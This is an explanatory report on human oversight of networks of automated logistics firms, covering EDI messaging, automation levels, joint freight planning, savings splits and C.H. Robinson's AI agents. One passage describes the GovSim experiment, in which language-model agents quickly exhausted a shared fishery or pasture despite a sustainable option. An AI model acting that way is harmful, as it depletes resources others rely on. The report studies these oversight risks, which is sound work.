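# Human oversight of networks of automated firms

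## What automated firms are and what overseeing many of them requires

An automated firm is a company in which software makes and carries out routine decisions, while people set goals, handle exceptions or take no part at all. Automated firms form a network when orders, contracts, data or shared software link them, so that one firm's decisions change what the others do. Logistics, the business of storing and moving goods, is a natural place to study these networks because a single delivery usually passes through several companies' systems.

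No sector yet runs wholly on automated firms. Much of the software in use is conventional, consisting of fixed rules and forecasting models. The newer element is the AI agent, a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions towards a goal, checking the results as it goes. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms for the Australian government. They found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connected their agents to one another deliberately, even in-house, and that agents dealing with outsiders had narrow jobs and strict limits. *Flowr* (2026), a proposed design for supermarkets, reports that the use of AI agents in retail supply chains remains largely unexplored in practice. Walmart is one exception. It uses agents from the company Pactum AI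 to handle a large number of smaller supplier negotiations, according to Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*.

### One shipment, from order to payment

Suppose a retailer needs another truckload of washing powder from a factory several hundred miles away. It must first decide how much to order and which warehouse should hold it. At Amazon, software already makes these decisions. According to the company's own account, Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, its systems forecast demand, choose products and quantities, spread them across warehouses, mark down prices where necessary and calculate the delivery dates customers see.

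The retailer's system then sends the factory an electronic purchase order, and here one firm's system meets another's for the first time. Companies exchange such messages in standard formats, a practice called electronic data interchange (EDI), in which each type of document has a number. Old Dominion's *EDI Shipping*, a list from a large American trucking company, includes these:

| Step | Message | Sender and receiver |
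|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchase order (850) | Buyer to seller |
| Request for a truck | Load tender (204) | Shipper to carrier |
| Reply | Acceptance or rejection (990) | Carrier to shipper |
| Progress | Shipment status (214) | Carrier to shipper or recipient |
| Bill | Freight invoice (210) | Carrier to customer |
| Payment | Payment order (820) | Payer to carrier |

Under Best Buy's *EDI Guidelines and Specifications for Carriers* (2018), a trucking company has two weeks from the start of the work to get load tenders and replies running.

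The shipper (the firm with goods to move) must next decide who will carry the load and at what price. In the American market for full truckloads, shippers and carriers settle most prices well in advance. *The end of "set it and forget it" pricing?* (Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi, 2022) describes how the shipper holds an auction in which carriers bid a price for each route. The contract fixes the price but commits neither side to a volume. When a load is ready, the shipper's transport management system offers it to the winning carrier. If that carrier refuses, the system tries the backup carriers in order, following a list called the routing guide, until one accepts or the search reaches a limit on price or time. The shipper may then turn to the spot market, where carriers advertise spare trucks and each load is priced separately. According to a 2007 estimate cited in the paper, contracted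 carriers take about 72% of loads, backups 23% and the spot market 5%. A backup can cost more than 18% above the contract price.

Carriers were slower to automate their side of this exchange. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) described the matching of shippers with carriers as still "surprisingly manual", often needing a person at one or both ends to confirm that the carrier would take the load. Freight brokers have since given some of this work to AI agents. C.H. Robinson's agents quote prices for sea and air cargo in two to three minutes and can suggest a port and an inland route.

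Payment is the last step. According to Supply Chain Digest (2022), 70% of Walmart Canada's freight invoices once needed manual reconciliation. That proportion fell below 1% after the company and 70 carriers adopted a shared record that follows each load from tender to proof of delivery and payment. According to Trucknews' *Walmart Canada leverages blockchain to solve a billing nightmare*, a truck's location signal can trigger a waiting charge when the truck crosses a set boundary, and the retailer's accounting system receives the final invoice and pays it automatically.

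Software can therefore make or prepare each of the main decisions about our truckload. But the examples come from different companies, and none covers the whole journey without people.

### Degrees of automation

At the lowest level of automation, software proposes an order quantity or a route, and a person decides. At the next level, software acts and people handle the exceptions, such as a load that every carrier has refused. At the highest level, no person takes part in the decision.

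Amazon's buying systems moved from the second degree to the third. In randomised trials lasting several months, algorithms managed some media products while staff managed others in the traditional way. Employees could override the algorithms but rarely did. Around 2014 the company made whole product categories "100% automated". Amazon Science reports that this improved availability and lowered costs, but gives no figures for either.

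The company still has hundreds of people answering questions from sellers and others about why stock levels have changed, and a single answer can take hundreds of hours of work. Even when no person is involved in a decision, a firm can still employ many people to deal with its effects. Trumpler and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy for supply chain agents, and a human owns the goal at every level. A company with no people remains an ambition. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI development ends with systems able to function as entire organisations.

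Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish an agent's authority, which is the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent might have authority to book any truck below a certain price but still have to ask a clerk to confirm each booking. If the clerk confirms everything without looking, the company has reached the third degree of automation in practice while its written procedures still describe the first, so an organisation chart is weak evidence of how much control people have.

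### From one firm to a network

A manager has authority only within their own company. Inside one firm, somebody can in principle read every log, change a rule and order a halt. When agents from different firms interact, as Reid and colleagues point out, each firm keeps its own records and monitoring and cannot inspect the other's agents. Once a firm's agent has committed to a purchase or passed on data, the firm can undo this only through the other firm's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which move at human speed.

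Amazon is an intermediate case. About 60% of its store's sales come through independent sellers who use its warehouses and transport but decide for themselves what to sell, how much to send in and what to charge. When space ran short during the Covid-19 pandemic, Amazon used its control of the warehouses to limit how much these sellers could restock. Nobody has equivalent control over a trucking market with thousands of shippers and carriers.

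Harm can also arise while every firm follows its rules. Freight provides a mild example. Contracted carriers accepted 81.9% of the loads shippers offered them in the slack market before July 2017, and 68.5% in the tight market that followed. The contracts allowed every refusal, and routing guides existed to deal with them. Yet shippers who ended up on the spot market in such conditions typically paid 35% above the contract price. The cause was a shortage of trucks, not software, but an inspector checking each firm's conduct against its contracts would have found nothing wrong.

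Simulations with AI agents have produced the same pattern in a stronger form. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, an experiment by Piatti and others in which language models drew on a shared resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models exhausted the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. It is uncertain how far this applies to real firms, which have contracts, regulators and reputations to protect. Hadfield and Koh argue that if many firms run copies of the same agent, those firms may all err in the same direction, whereas mistakes by many different people tend to cancel out.

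Speed also makes oversight difficult. Amazon reports that its systems optimise billions of order fulfilment plans a day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each plan would get through 480 in an eight-hour shift, so reviewing one billion plans a day would take about two million reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent working through a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points instead, which companies should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Where agents work across organisations, it assigns oversight of the chain to whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that hands out tasks to the agents. That works if such an operator exists, but our retailer, factory and trucking company exchange messages as equals, and none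 of them hands out tasks to the others.

Kill switches and rollbacks, the usual emergency tools, might not be effective against AI agents, and some consequential actions may be impossible to reverse, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Even effective oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the reason for using agents. When NIST, the US standards agency, launched a standards initiative in February 2026, it cited the practical impossibility of humans overseeing long-running agents in real time, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The same paper finds no validated method for judging whether oversight stays in proportion to risk along a chain of agents.

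A network of automated firms is under meaningful oversight if people can see what it is doing, understand it, and act before harm spreads, and if they have the authority and the means to do so.

- Who can see the whole? Walmart Canada's shared record shows each transaction only to the parties involved in it. That protects commercial secrets, but it also means a carrier sees its own loads and no one else's.
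- Who can act in time? A person who learns of a fault after the trucks have left can only limit the damage.
- With what authority? A regulator, a platform owner and a company manager can each order different things to stop, and none of them may be able to stop everything.
- What still works if the automation stops? The answer depends on the manual fallback: the staff, stock and procedures that let a firm or sector keep working without its software.

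### The ironies of automation

Putting a person in charge of an automated system does not settle the second and fourth of these questions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with the designer, who sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

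Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so that the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator called to an emergency also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Failures also tend to need unusual actions, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average despite having had little recent practice.

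Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when a company had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

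*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue), and agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Developers who supervise coding agents come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programming and users' own reports, so applying it to freight is an inference, though a reasonable one.

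The argument applies less to work in which exceptions are common. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience controlling the process. A freight planner who handles dozens of refused loads a week gets similar practice. The difficulty grows as automation improves and exceptions become rare. At Walmart Canada, a clerk who once reconciled most invoices by hand would now see fewer than one in a hundred, which is good for the carriers but gives the clerk little practice for the day the shared record fails.

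Bainbridge advised that a system should shut down a process automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down manually. If failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. This advice is harder to apply to a network of firms, because a halt that is cheap for one company may leave its customers without deliveries.

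To preserve skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

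## Planning freight jointly across firms

Trucks often drive home empty because the company that made the delivery has nothing to bring back, even when another company has goods going the same way. In 2025, British-registered heavy goods vehicles ran empty for 5,897 million of the 18,975 million kilometres they drove within the UK, or 31%, up from 30% the year before, according to the government's *Domestic road freight statistics, United Kingdom* (2026). American carriers reported driving an average of 16.7% of their miles empty in 2024, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. That figure comes from the research institute ATRI, which found that empty mileage "remained elevated" in 2025 (ATRI, 2026). The British and American figures cover different fleets, since the British survey samples all goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, while ATRI relies on carriers that take part in its benchmarking.

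Some of this distance is unavoidable, since a milk tanker cannot carry washing powder home. Cutting the rest is the main attraction of joint optimisation, which means choosing several firms' plans together to lower their total cost, instead of each firm lowering its own. Another attraction is filling half-full trucks. In *Results of Pilot cases operated and validated in real market*, a report on the EU-funded NexTrust project, Peeters, Bogen and Stumm (2018) estimate that shipments travelling alone in a truck they do not fill use about 43% of its capacity on average.

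### The planning problem

A carrier that plans its own routes has to collect loads and deliver them by the promised times with a limited number of trucks. Firms that plan jointly face a similar problem, except that any participating truck may carry any participating firm's load.

Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of driving from place i to place j, and let xᵢⱼₖ be 1 if truck k makes that trip and 0 if it does not. The aim is to

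minimise Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼₖ, summed over all trucks k and all pairs of places i and j,

subject to four conditions:

- Exactly one truck collects each load, and the same truck later delivers it.
- Each truck follows an unbroken route that starts and ends at its own depot.
- Each load r arrives at a time tᵣ within its delivery window, so that aᵣ ≤ tᵣ ≤ bᵣ.
- The goods on truck k never exceed its capacity Qₖ.

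In their survey *Collaborative vehicle routing*, Gansterer and Hartl (2017) write that a carrier planning alone maximises its own profit, which is what customers pay for its loads minus the cost of carrying them. A joint plan maximises the carriers' total profit. If customers pay the same whoever carries the goods, maximising total profit means minimising total cost.

In theory, the best joint plan can never cost more than the firms' separate plans combined, because the firms could always choose to keep them. In practice, the firms also have to pay for coordination, and someone has to work out the joint plan.

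### Four ways to reach a joint plan

| Method | What it needs to know | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Every firm's loads, costs, trucks and deadlines | The planner, within limits the firms have agreed |
| Load-matching platform | The loads and spare trucks that firms post | Each firm accepts or refuses; the platform's owner sets the rules |
| Auction | The loads firms offer and their bids | The auctioneer allocates loads; firms choose what to offer and bid |
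| Negotiation between agents | Each agent knows its own firm's position and what other agents disclose | Each firm limits its own agent; nobody controls the whole |

Gansterer and Hartl point out that a central planner with full information faces an ordinary optimisation problem, though a very large one, because it must route several fleets at once. They suggest that a planner could also try to limit how many loads the firms exchange. The plan would then save less but stay closer to what each firm would have chosen for itself.

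A load-matching platform needs much less data. Companies post loads or spare trucks and look for a partner. Freight brokers, including C.H. Robinson with its AI agents, do similar work. But pairing loads one at a time can miss the best overall plan. For example, a truck with several possible return loads might take the only one that a second truck could have carried, so the second truck goes home empty. Gansterer and Hartl expect relatively low gains from exchanges without auctions, because participants have no structured information about what the others want. But in one study they cite, an express carrier network came close to the results of central planning once it had real-time decision support and a suitable compensation system.

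Bids in an auction reveal some of the missing information. The usual design has five phases. Carriers first choose which loads to put into a common pool. The auctioneer groups these into bundles, the carriers bid, the auctioneer picks the winning combination, and the participants share the profit. Bundles matter because a delivery to a distant town may lose money alone but make money when combined with another delivery nearby. The number of possible bundles grows quickly with the number of loads, and 20 loads can form more than a million. Gansterer and Hartl found in earlier work that an auctioneer can offer a relatively small selection of attractive bundles with little loss in quality.

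Auctions also give carriers a reason to put their worst loads into the pool, keep their best ones and bid for other firms' good loads. If every carrier does this, the pool contains few loads worth bidding for. As of 2017, most research dealt with only one of the five phases, and the survey found no integrated framework ready for practical use.

Agents can negotiate without an auctioneer. In *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) bargain over which carriers should work together and how to divide the gain. One agent proposes a group and a split, and the others accept or reject the proposal. The quality of the routes depends partly on how well the agents bargain, and a firm with a poor negotiator could lose out even if the plan lowers total cost.

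### Dividing the savings

Whatever the method, carriers have to agree on who keeps the savings, which can be harder than finding the routes. Suppose carrier A has a load to take from X to Y, 300 km away, while B and C each have a load to take from Y to X. Each carrier is based in the town where its load starts, so if they plan separately, each drives 600 km, half of it empty, for a total of 1,800 km.

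If A pairs with B, one truck can take A's load out and B's load back, so the pair drives 600 km instead of 1,200. A and C can do the same. B and C save nothing together, because their loads go the same way. All three together also save only 600 km, because A's truck can bring only one load back.

The most widely used rule for dividing such a gain is the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. It considers every order in which the firms could join the group, records how much each firm adds when it arrives, and pays each firm its average. Three firms can arrive in six orders. A adds 600 km whenever it arrives second or last, because a partner is already waiting, and this happens in four of the six. B adds 600 only when it arrives directly after A with C still to come, which happens once, and the same goes for C. The shares are therefore:

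- A: 4/6 × 600 = 400 km
- B: 1/6 × 600 = 100 km
- C: 1/6 × 600 = 100 km

Each firm's share reflects what it contributes, so many people regard the rule as fair. But A and B together receive 500 km, and they could have 600 km by leaving C out. If they split that 450 to 150, both would be better off. C could then offer A a better deal, and B could respond with an even better one.

A split is stable if no group of firms could do better by leaving and planning on its own. Game theorists call the set of stable splits the core. Here A and B must together receive at least 600 km, which leaves nothing for C. The same is true of A and C, which leaves nothing for B, so the only stable split gives A all 600 km.

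B and C then gain nothing by taking part, and even a small cost of joining would keep them away. A contract that stopped firms from leaving for a year could keep the Shapley split in place, but A would have to be willing to sign it.

The result is also sensitive to the balance of freight. If a carrier D joins with a load from X to Y, the four firms can form two pairs and save 1,200 km. The Shapley value then gives each firm 300 km, and no group can do better by leaving. Without D, B and C each received 100 km, and the deal was unstable.

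*Stable allocations for choice-based collaborative price setting* (2021) found the same conflict among firms that cooperate by exchanging market share. A rule that priced the exchanged market share at a single rate always gave a stable split, while the Shapley value and two simpler proportional rules sometimes did not.

### Savings in simulations and in trials

In simulations, central planning typically improves on separate planning by 20–30%, according to Gansterer and Hartl. In one study using real cases from Bogotá, joint planning cut the distance travelled by 25.6%. Most of this work assumes that the planner faces no uncertainty. In a study where customer demand varied at random, joint planning lowered costs by around 4%, and by 7.3% at most. Each additional partner tends to add less than the one before.

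Trials with real goods have given more modest results. In a NexTrust pilot, Belgian producers of frozen food combined deliveries to Germany, Austria and destinations within Belgium. They sent their orders to a logistics company acting as a "control tower", whose staff built the shared loads largely by hand. Peeters and colleagues compared what the trucks did with two calculated alternatives:

| How the orders travelled | Loads | Average pallets per load | Emissions (kg CO₂e) |
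|---|---|---|---|
| Every order separately (calculated) | 1,216 | 7 | 522,008 |
| Each producer combining its own orders (simulated) | 685 | 13 | 337,181 |
| Producers also combining orders with each other (actual) | 538 | 16 | 294,629 |

The project reported 56% fewer trips, but most of that reduction required no cooperation between firms. Joint planning cut the number of loads from 685 to 538, a fall of 21%, and reduced emissions by 13%. (The report gives the total cut in emissions as 52%, but its own figures give 44%.) Costs fell by only about 2%. Freight rates on these routes were already very competitive, and one producer stopped combining loads in ways it had before the pilot.

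In a second NexTrust pilot, emissions rose even though the trucks were fuller. Four Belgian biscuit makers sent goods to a shared warehouse, from which mixed loads went on to retailers. Over four weeks, the average truck was 91% full, compared with 48% in the same weeks a year earlier, although the earlier figure ignored any other companies' goods on board. The number of trips hardly changed, from 65 to 67, because goods now travelled first to the warehouse and then to the retailer's depot. Average distance rose from 72 km to 115 km, and total emissions rose by 36%. The organisers had not chosen the warehouse's location to minimise distance, and the scheme was too small to make a profit.

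Recruiting more firms was difficult because suppliers and retailers were waiting for each other to join. Suppliers would not move their stock to the warehouse unless it served 80% of their delivery points, and retailers wanted 80% of their suppliers to use it. The organisers signed up the retailers first, since joining committed them to less.

Load matching has produced small but real gains in South West England. Trans.INFO's *Freight-matching pilot cuts empty miles in South West* reports that hauliers in a regional pilot used the Haulage Exchange platform to find 65 return loads covering 9,195 miles (about 14,800 km). They earned over £68,000 and saved nearly 8 tonnes of CO₂. The figures come from the platform's owner, and the £68,000 is revenue, not cost savings. Multimodal's *South West hauliers save nearly 8 tonnes of CO2* reports that regional transport bodies provided funding and guidance.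 The distance covered is tiny compared with the 5.9 billion km that British trucks ran empty in 2025.

The longest-running example is an ordinary business arrangement between the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and the logistics company NFT, which collect goods from more than 240 manufacturers and combine them at three hubs. Average vehicle fill rose by 20% over more than 15 years, according to *Freight Carbon Review 2017 industry collaboration*, though other changes during that time may have contributed. A single retailer and its logistics partner organised the scheme, so the manufacturers did not have to negotiate with one another.

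The real-world evidence that joint planning leads to fuller trucks is stronger than the evidence that it lowers costs. None of these schemes used AI agents to make the joint plan. Better software might have found combinations that the control tower's staff missed, but it could not by itself have changed the freight rates or persuaded more suppliers to join.

### Prototypes in which agents make the deals

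Researchers have built prototypes in which software agents do the negotiating. *On Implementing Autonomous Supply Chains* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2023) describes one for a fictional wholesaler, the Cambridge Meat Company. Seven agents represented a supplier, the wholesaler, two retailers, a logistics company and two delivery firms, and an eighth handled administration.

When the wholesaler's stock falls to a set level, its agent searches a directory for suppliers and asks them for proposals. It negotiates with one supplier, whose agent requests delivery options from the logistics agent. Once all sides agree, the logistics agent assigns the job to a delivery firm, and that firm's agent reports the meat's location and temperature. The researchers recorded this data in advance by cycling around Cambridge with a sensor and a smartphone.

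The prototype shows that agents from different firms can complete an order by exchanging messages, but no meat or money changed hands. The agents follow simple rules. The wholesaler agent, for example, accepts an order if it has enough stock and the price is above its expected price. The logistics agent picks at random from the eligible delivery firms, so the system does not optimise transport. The agents also cannot rearrange a delivery after a disruption. One of the researchers worked for Fetch.ai, the company whose software framework the prototype used.

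Researchers have developed software agents for supply chains since the 1990s, but few companies have adopted them. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the cost and expertise required, which shut out smaller firms, and to the need for every partner to agree on message formats. Earlier agents also handled complex or changing problems poorly. Agents built on large language models could lower these barriers because people can instruct them in ordinary language. Such an agent could also work with a clerk at a company that has no agent of its own.

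Jannelli and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation of stock management. Agents represented successive firms in a supply chain, and each could communicate with its immediate neighbours but could not see the whole chain. They had to agree on order quantities and avoid the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from retailer to factory. The researchers compared simpler and more elaborate communication, with and without tools such as mathematical solvers. Tools improved performance significantly in some situations, while in others improving communication was more useful. The researchers considered the agents promising but warned managers about their limitations. Those limitations may have eased, since language models have improved a great deal since 2024. However, the experiment did not test whether agents can route several firms' trucks.

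### How a late truck affects several firms

An empty return trip is wasteful, but it also provides slack. If firm A's truck has no return load, a two-hour delay on the way out affects only A's customer. If the truck is due to bring back firm B's load, the delay can affect B's customer too.

Suppose one truck carries loads for three firms, and the first delivery is 120 minutes late. If the schedule has 60 spare minutes before each later delivery, the second arrives 60 minutes late and the third is on time. With only 15 spare minutes, the second is 105 minutes late and the third is 90 minutes late. Each delay equals the previous one minus the spare time, or zero if the spare time is longer. A plan that minimises only distance tends to remove spare time, because waiting trucks look like wasted capacity.

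In the biscuit pilot, for example, the organisers had to arrange four rush trips, two in and two out, when the shared warehouse ran out of stock. Without those trips, the trucks would have been 93% full instead of 91%.

Joint planning can also help with disruptions, since a larger pool has more trucks that could take over a delayed load. Gansterer and Hartl describe a simulation of the German food industry that included random events and revised its plans as it ran. In that simulation, the cooperative strategy clearly outperformed separate planning. How well joint planning handles disruptions therefore depends largely on whether the planner can revise routes quickly and whether it takes punctuality into account. It could add a penalty for late deliveries to the cost it minimises, or require a minimum gap between jobs, in exchange for somewhat longer routes.

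Under joint planning, someone still has to decide whose goods wait. A dispatcher at one carrier can put an important customer first, but a joint planner has to choose between customers of different firms. If a delivery is late, firm B's customer will complain to B, even if the truck belongs to firm A and the planner made the decision. The frozen food pilot also shifted risk between firms by requiring shippers to bear the risk of unused truck space, which normally falls on carriers.

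### Why firms keep their data to themselves

The best joint plan needs the data that firms are least willing to share. A list of loads shows a rival who a carrier's customers are and how often they ship. The carrier's costs and prices show how far the rival would have to undercut it to win those customers. Carriers may therefore refuse to use a central planner even when it would save them money.

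Bargaining gives carriers another reason to withhold information. In the three-carrier example, B and C both need a truck going the same way. If A knows only about B, A and B might split the 600 km equally. Once A learns about C, it can play B and C off against each other until neither gets anything. B and C are therefore better off if A does not see the whole market, although a planner would need to see it.

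Competition law also limits what firms may share. *Collaborative electric vehicle routing with meet points* (2023) warns that using the Shapley value to divide profits could create antitrust risks. Data that help carriers fill empty trucks could also help them keep prices high.

NexTrust used a neutral trustee, an organisation that receives each firm's confidential data and passes on only what the others need. In the frozen food pilot, the trustee analysed the producers' shipments, chose the routes for the trial and calculated each firm's share of the savings. This gives the trustee a view of the whole network that no participant has. The firms must also rely on the trustee to be honest and competent, since they cannot easily check a calculation based on their rivals' data.

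For the biscuit warehouse, Peeters and colleagues recommended dividing this power. One organisation would act as trustee, manage the membership and share out the gains, while a separate logistics company ran the warehouse and trucks. The member firms should be able to replace either one without shutting down the platform. If planning were automated, the firms would need to keep usable copies of their own orders and enough staff to plan deliveries during the changeover.

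## C.H. Robinson's AI agents in freight brokerage

A freight broker already holds some of the information that shippers and carriers keep from one another. If every contracted carrier refuses our load of washing powder, the shipper might pay a broker $2,000 to move it, and the broker might find a carrier that will take it for $1,700. The broker keeps the $300 difference, which has to cover its staff and software. Unlike NexTrust's neutral trustee, the broker earns more by charging the shipper more or paying the carrier less.

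C.H. Robinson is the biggest freight broker in the United States. According to its May 2026 slides, it handles 37 million shipments a year for more than 75,000 customers and has more than 450,000 carriers under contract (C.H. Robinson, 2026). It built its first AI agent in 2023 and now runs hundreds. Most of its trucking business is ordinary brokerage, but a separate division, Managed Solutions, runs customers' entire transport operations. The trade calls this service fourth-party logistics (4PL). The division's president, Jordan Kass, described it as "a logistics department in a box" in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson's next AI step*.

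### From quote to payment

Nearly all the figures on the agents' performance come from C.H. Robinson itself. Its chief financial officer, Damon Lee, gave the trucking quote figures below in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, and the rest come from the company's slides and press releases.

| Task | Before | With agents | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking quote by email | 17–20 minutes; 60–65% of requests answered | 32 seconds; all requests answered | Set the pricing strategy, give feedback |
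| Order by email | Up to 4 hours | 90 seconds | Set up and maintain the order models |
| Pickup or delivery appointment | No figure | 1 minute | Maintain a model for each location |
| Check on a missed pickup | Phone calls and website searches | 95% of checks automated | Handle exceptions |
| Ocean freight quote | 2–3 days | 2–3 minutes | No details |
| US customs paperwork | Manual handling | 23% less time | Validation and compliance |

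In C.H. Robinson's quoting process, generative AI handles emails and a separate pricing engine calculates the quotes. The company already had the engine, but someone had to read each customer's email and pass on the answer. In 2024, the company announced that the AI could do this, at first in an average of 2 minutes 13 seconds.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. A C.H. Robinson account manager says on Microsoft's website that quotes used to take hours, whereas Lee said 17 to 20 minutes. The longer figure may include time the email spent waiting in an inbox. C.H. Robinson says that an emailed order could wait up to four hours, although entering one load's details took seven minutes on average. Answering every request may be worth more to the company than answering quickly. Lee put the number of requests at about 600,000 a year, so more than 200,000 a year used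 to go unanswered or get a late reply.

A second agent adjusts the pricing strategy. Managers used to set a target, such as a profit margin, and check the results after a month or a quarter. Lee described setting a strategy at 8 a.m. and the agent testing it by 8:05, then changing it two minutes later if it brings in too little volume or margin. This can happen hundreds of times a day. According to the company's slides, account teams still set and maintain each customer's pricing strategy. Both accounts can be true if people set the goal and leave the agent to choose how to reach it. But nobody can review hundreds of changes a day before they take effect, so staff can only judge afterwards whether the results look acceptable, as Bainbridge warned.

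Once an order is in the system, other agents request a time slot at the warehouse and help find a carrier. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that it has automated appointments at 42,000 locations, and that carriers book AI-recommended loads four times faster.

C.H. Robinson says it uses two AI agents to handle missed pickups in less-than-truckload (LTL) freight, where one truck carries small shipments from up to 20 shippers. If the truck is late or the goods are not ready, another truck has to come the next day, which can disrupt other customers' pickups. One agent now calls the carrier to find out what happened and, if the goods were collected, records the time. If the goods were not ready, the second agent decides what to do next. Some cases go to a person. The two agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once.

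C.H. Robinson says its AI agents save over 350 hours of manual work a day and have cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. The broker's own procedures had caused some of those trips. When staff could not find out what had happened to a shipment, they had to offer it to carriers again, and the next truck sometimes arrived after the goods had gone. So part of the saving comes from better information, which a larger staff could also have gathered, though at a higher cost.

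International freight needs more agents, sometimes over a dozen for a single task. To price a shipment from Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means, and another checks the terminals' changing fees every day. C.H. Robinson reports that the agents had delivered more than 80,000 ocean and air quotes by October 2026.

Ocean booking is at an earlier stage. Agents began handling requests in China in August 2026, and the company expects to use them worldwide in early 2027. Online forms and data links had automated only about 5% of ocean and air booking requests in roughly ten years, because bookings come from customers' suppliers, and one customer might have 50 of them. Suppliers do not need to connect their own systems to agents that can read ordinary emails, which supports Jannelli and colleagues' argument for language models.

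### What the 92% covers

C.H. Robinson says its technology autonomously handles 92% of shipments for 4PL customers of Managed Solutions. The figure does not describe the company's 37 million shipments as a whole. For these 4PL customers, the Lean AI Planner coordinates agents from the time an order is created until the carrier is paid, across road, sea, air and rail.

In its announcement, C.H. Robinson (2026) does not say how many shipments were involved or define "autonomously", so a shipment might count even if a person stepped in once to correct an address. Managed Solutions is also easier to automate than ordinary brokerage. Its agents have information on each customer's procedures, regular carriers and delivery sites, whereas a broker may get an email about a single load on an unfamiliar route.

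The 92% figure still leaves out about one shipment in 12. If people handle those shipments, that may be enough to keep them in practice.

### Can the system repair itself?

In 2026 the company added the Lean AI Engineer, which studies the results of the Planner's decisions and looks for improvements. The company says the Engineer can assess a whole supply chain in 25 to 30 minutes, while a conventional review takes up to four weeks. Kass said that if a customer sends three less-than-truckload shipments to the same place on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the Engineer might suggest sending one full truck a week instead.

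For one early customer, the Engineer calculated that weekly shipping would cut the number of loads by 17% across 20 locations and save over $1 million a year. For another, it calculated that serving three delivery locations from one pickup would cut loads by 81% and costs by 40%. These figures are projections. Weekly shipping leaves less slack, since a late truck delays a week's supply. The company recognises this problem and says the Engineer would not suggest weekly deliveries to a car-parts maker supplying an assembly line five days a week.

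Kass claims that the combined system will "heal itself when something breaks", before an alert goes off or a person notices. This could mean finding a new carrier for one delayed load, which is the kind of work the Planner already does. It could also mean changing the Planner's rules for choosing carriers, which would affect every later shipment. Kass appears to mean both, since he says that the Engineer "adapts logic".

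The company's own descriptions offer little evidence that the system changes its rules without people. The announcement describes self-repair in the future tense. At launch, the Engineer identified possible savings, and its next planned task was to spot carriers whose service was getting worse and recommend a response. On its *Lean AI Engineer* page, C.H. Robinson says the product gives customers recommendations and does not replace human decision-making. But in the company's *Lean AI supply chain orchestration*, Kass describes technology that can resolve exceptions and improve continuously "without human intervention". Most likely, agents handle many everyday disruptions alone, while people still decide on larger changes such as a new shipping schedule.

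Self-repair could also hide a developing fault, as Bainbridge warned of automatic controllers. If a carrier started refusing loads because it was losing drivers, the agents could keep moving its loads to backup carriers. Every delivery would arrive on time, and nobody would see a problem until the backups ran out of capacity. A manager could catch the problem early only if the system reported its successful repairs as well as its failures.

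### Evidence beyond the press releases

C.H. Robinson's financial results support the claim that it needs fewer people. In the third quarter of 2026, its average headcount was 10.4% lower than a year earlier, while shipments in its North American trucking division rose 3.5%, according to Zacks' *C.H. Robinson (CHRW) Up 13.7% Since Last Earnings Report*. If the whole company's volume grew at that rate, each employee handled roughly 15% more freight. The division had also outperformed a general freight shipment index for 14 straight quarters.

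The results cannot show how much of this came from AI agents, because the company was also cutting other costs. Profits also rose with freight prices. Truckload customers paid 31.5% more per mile than a year earlier, although the company's cost of hiring carriers rose slightly faster.

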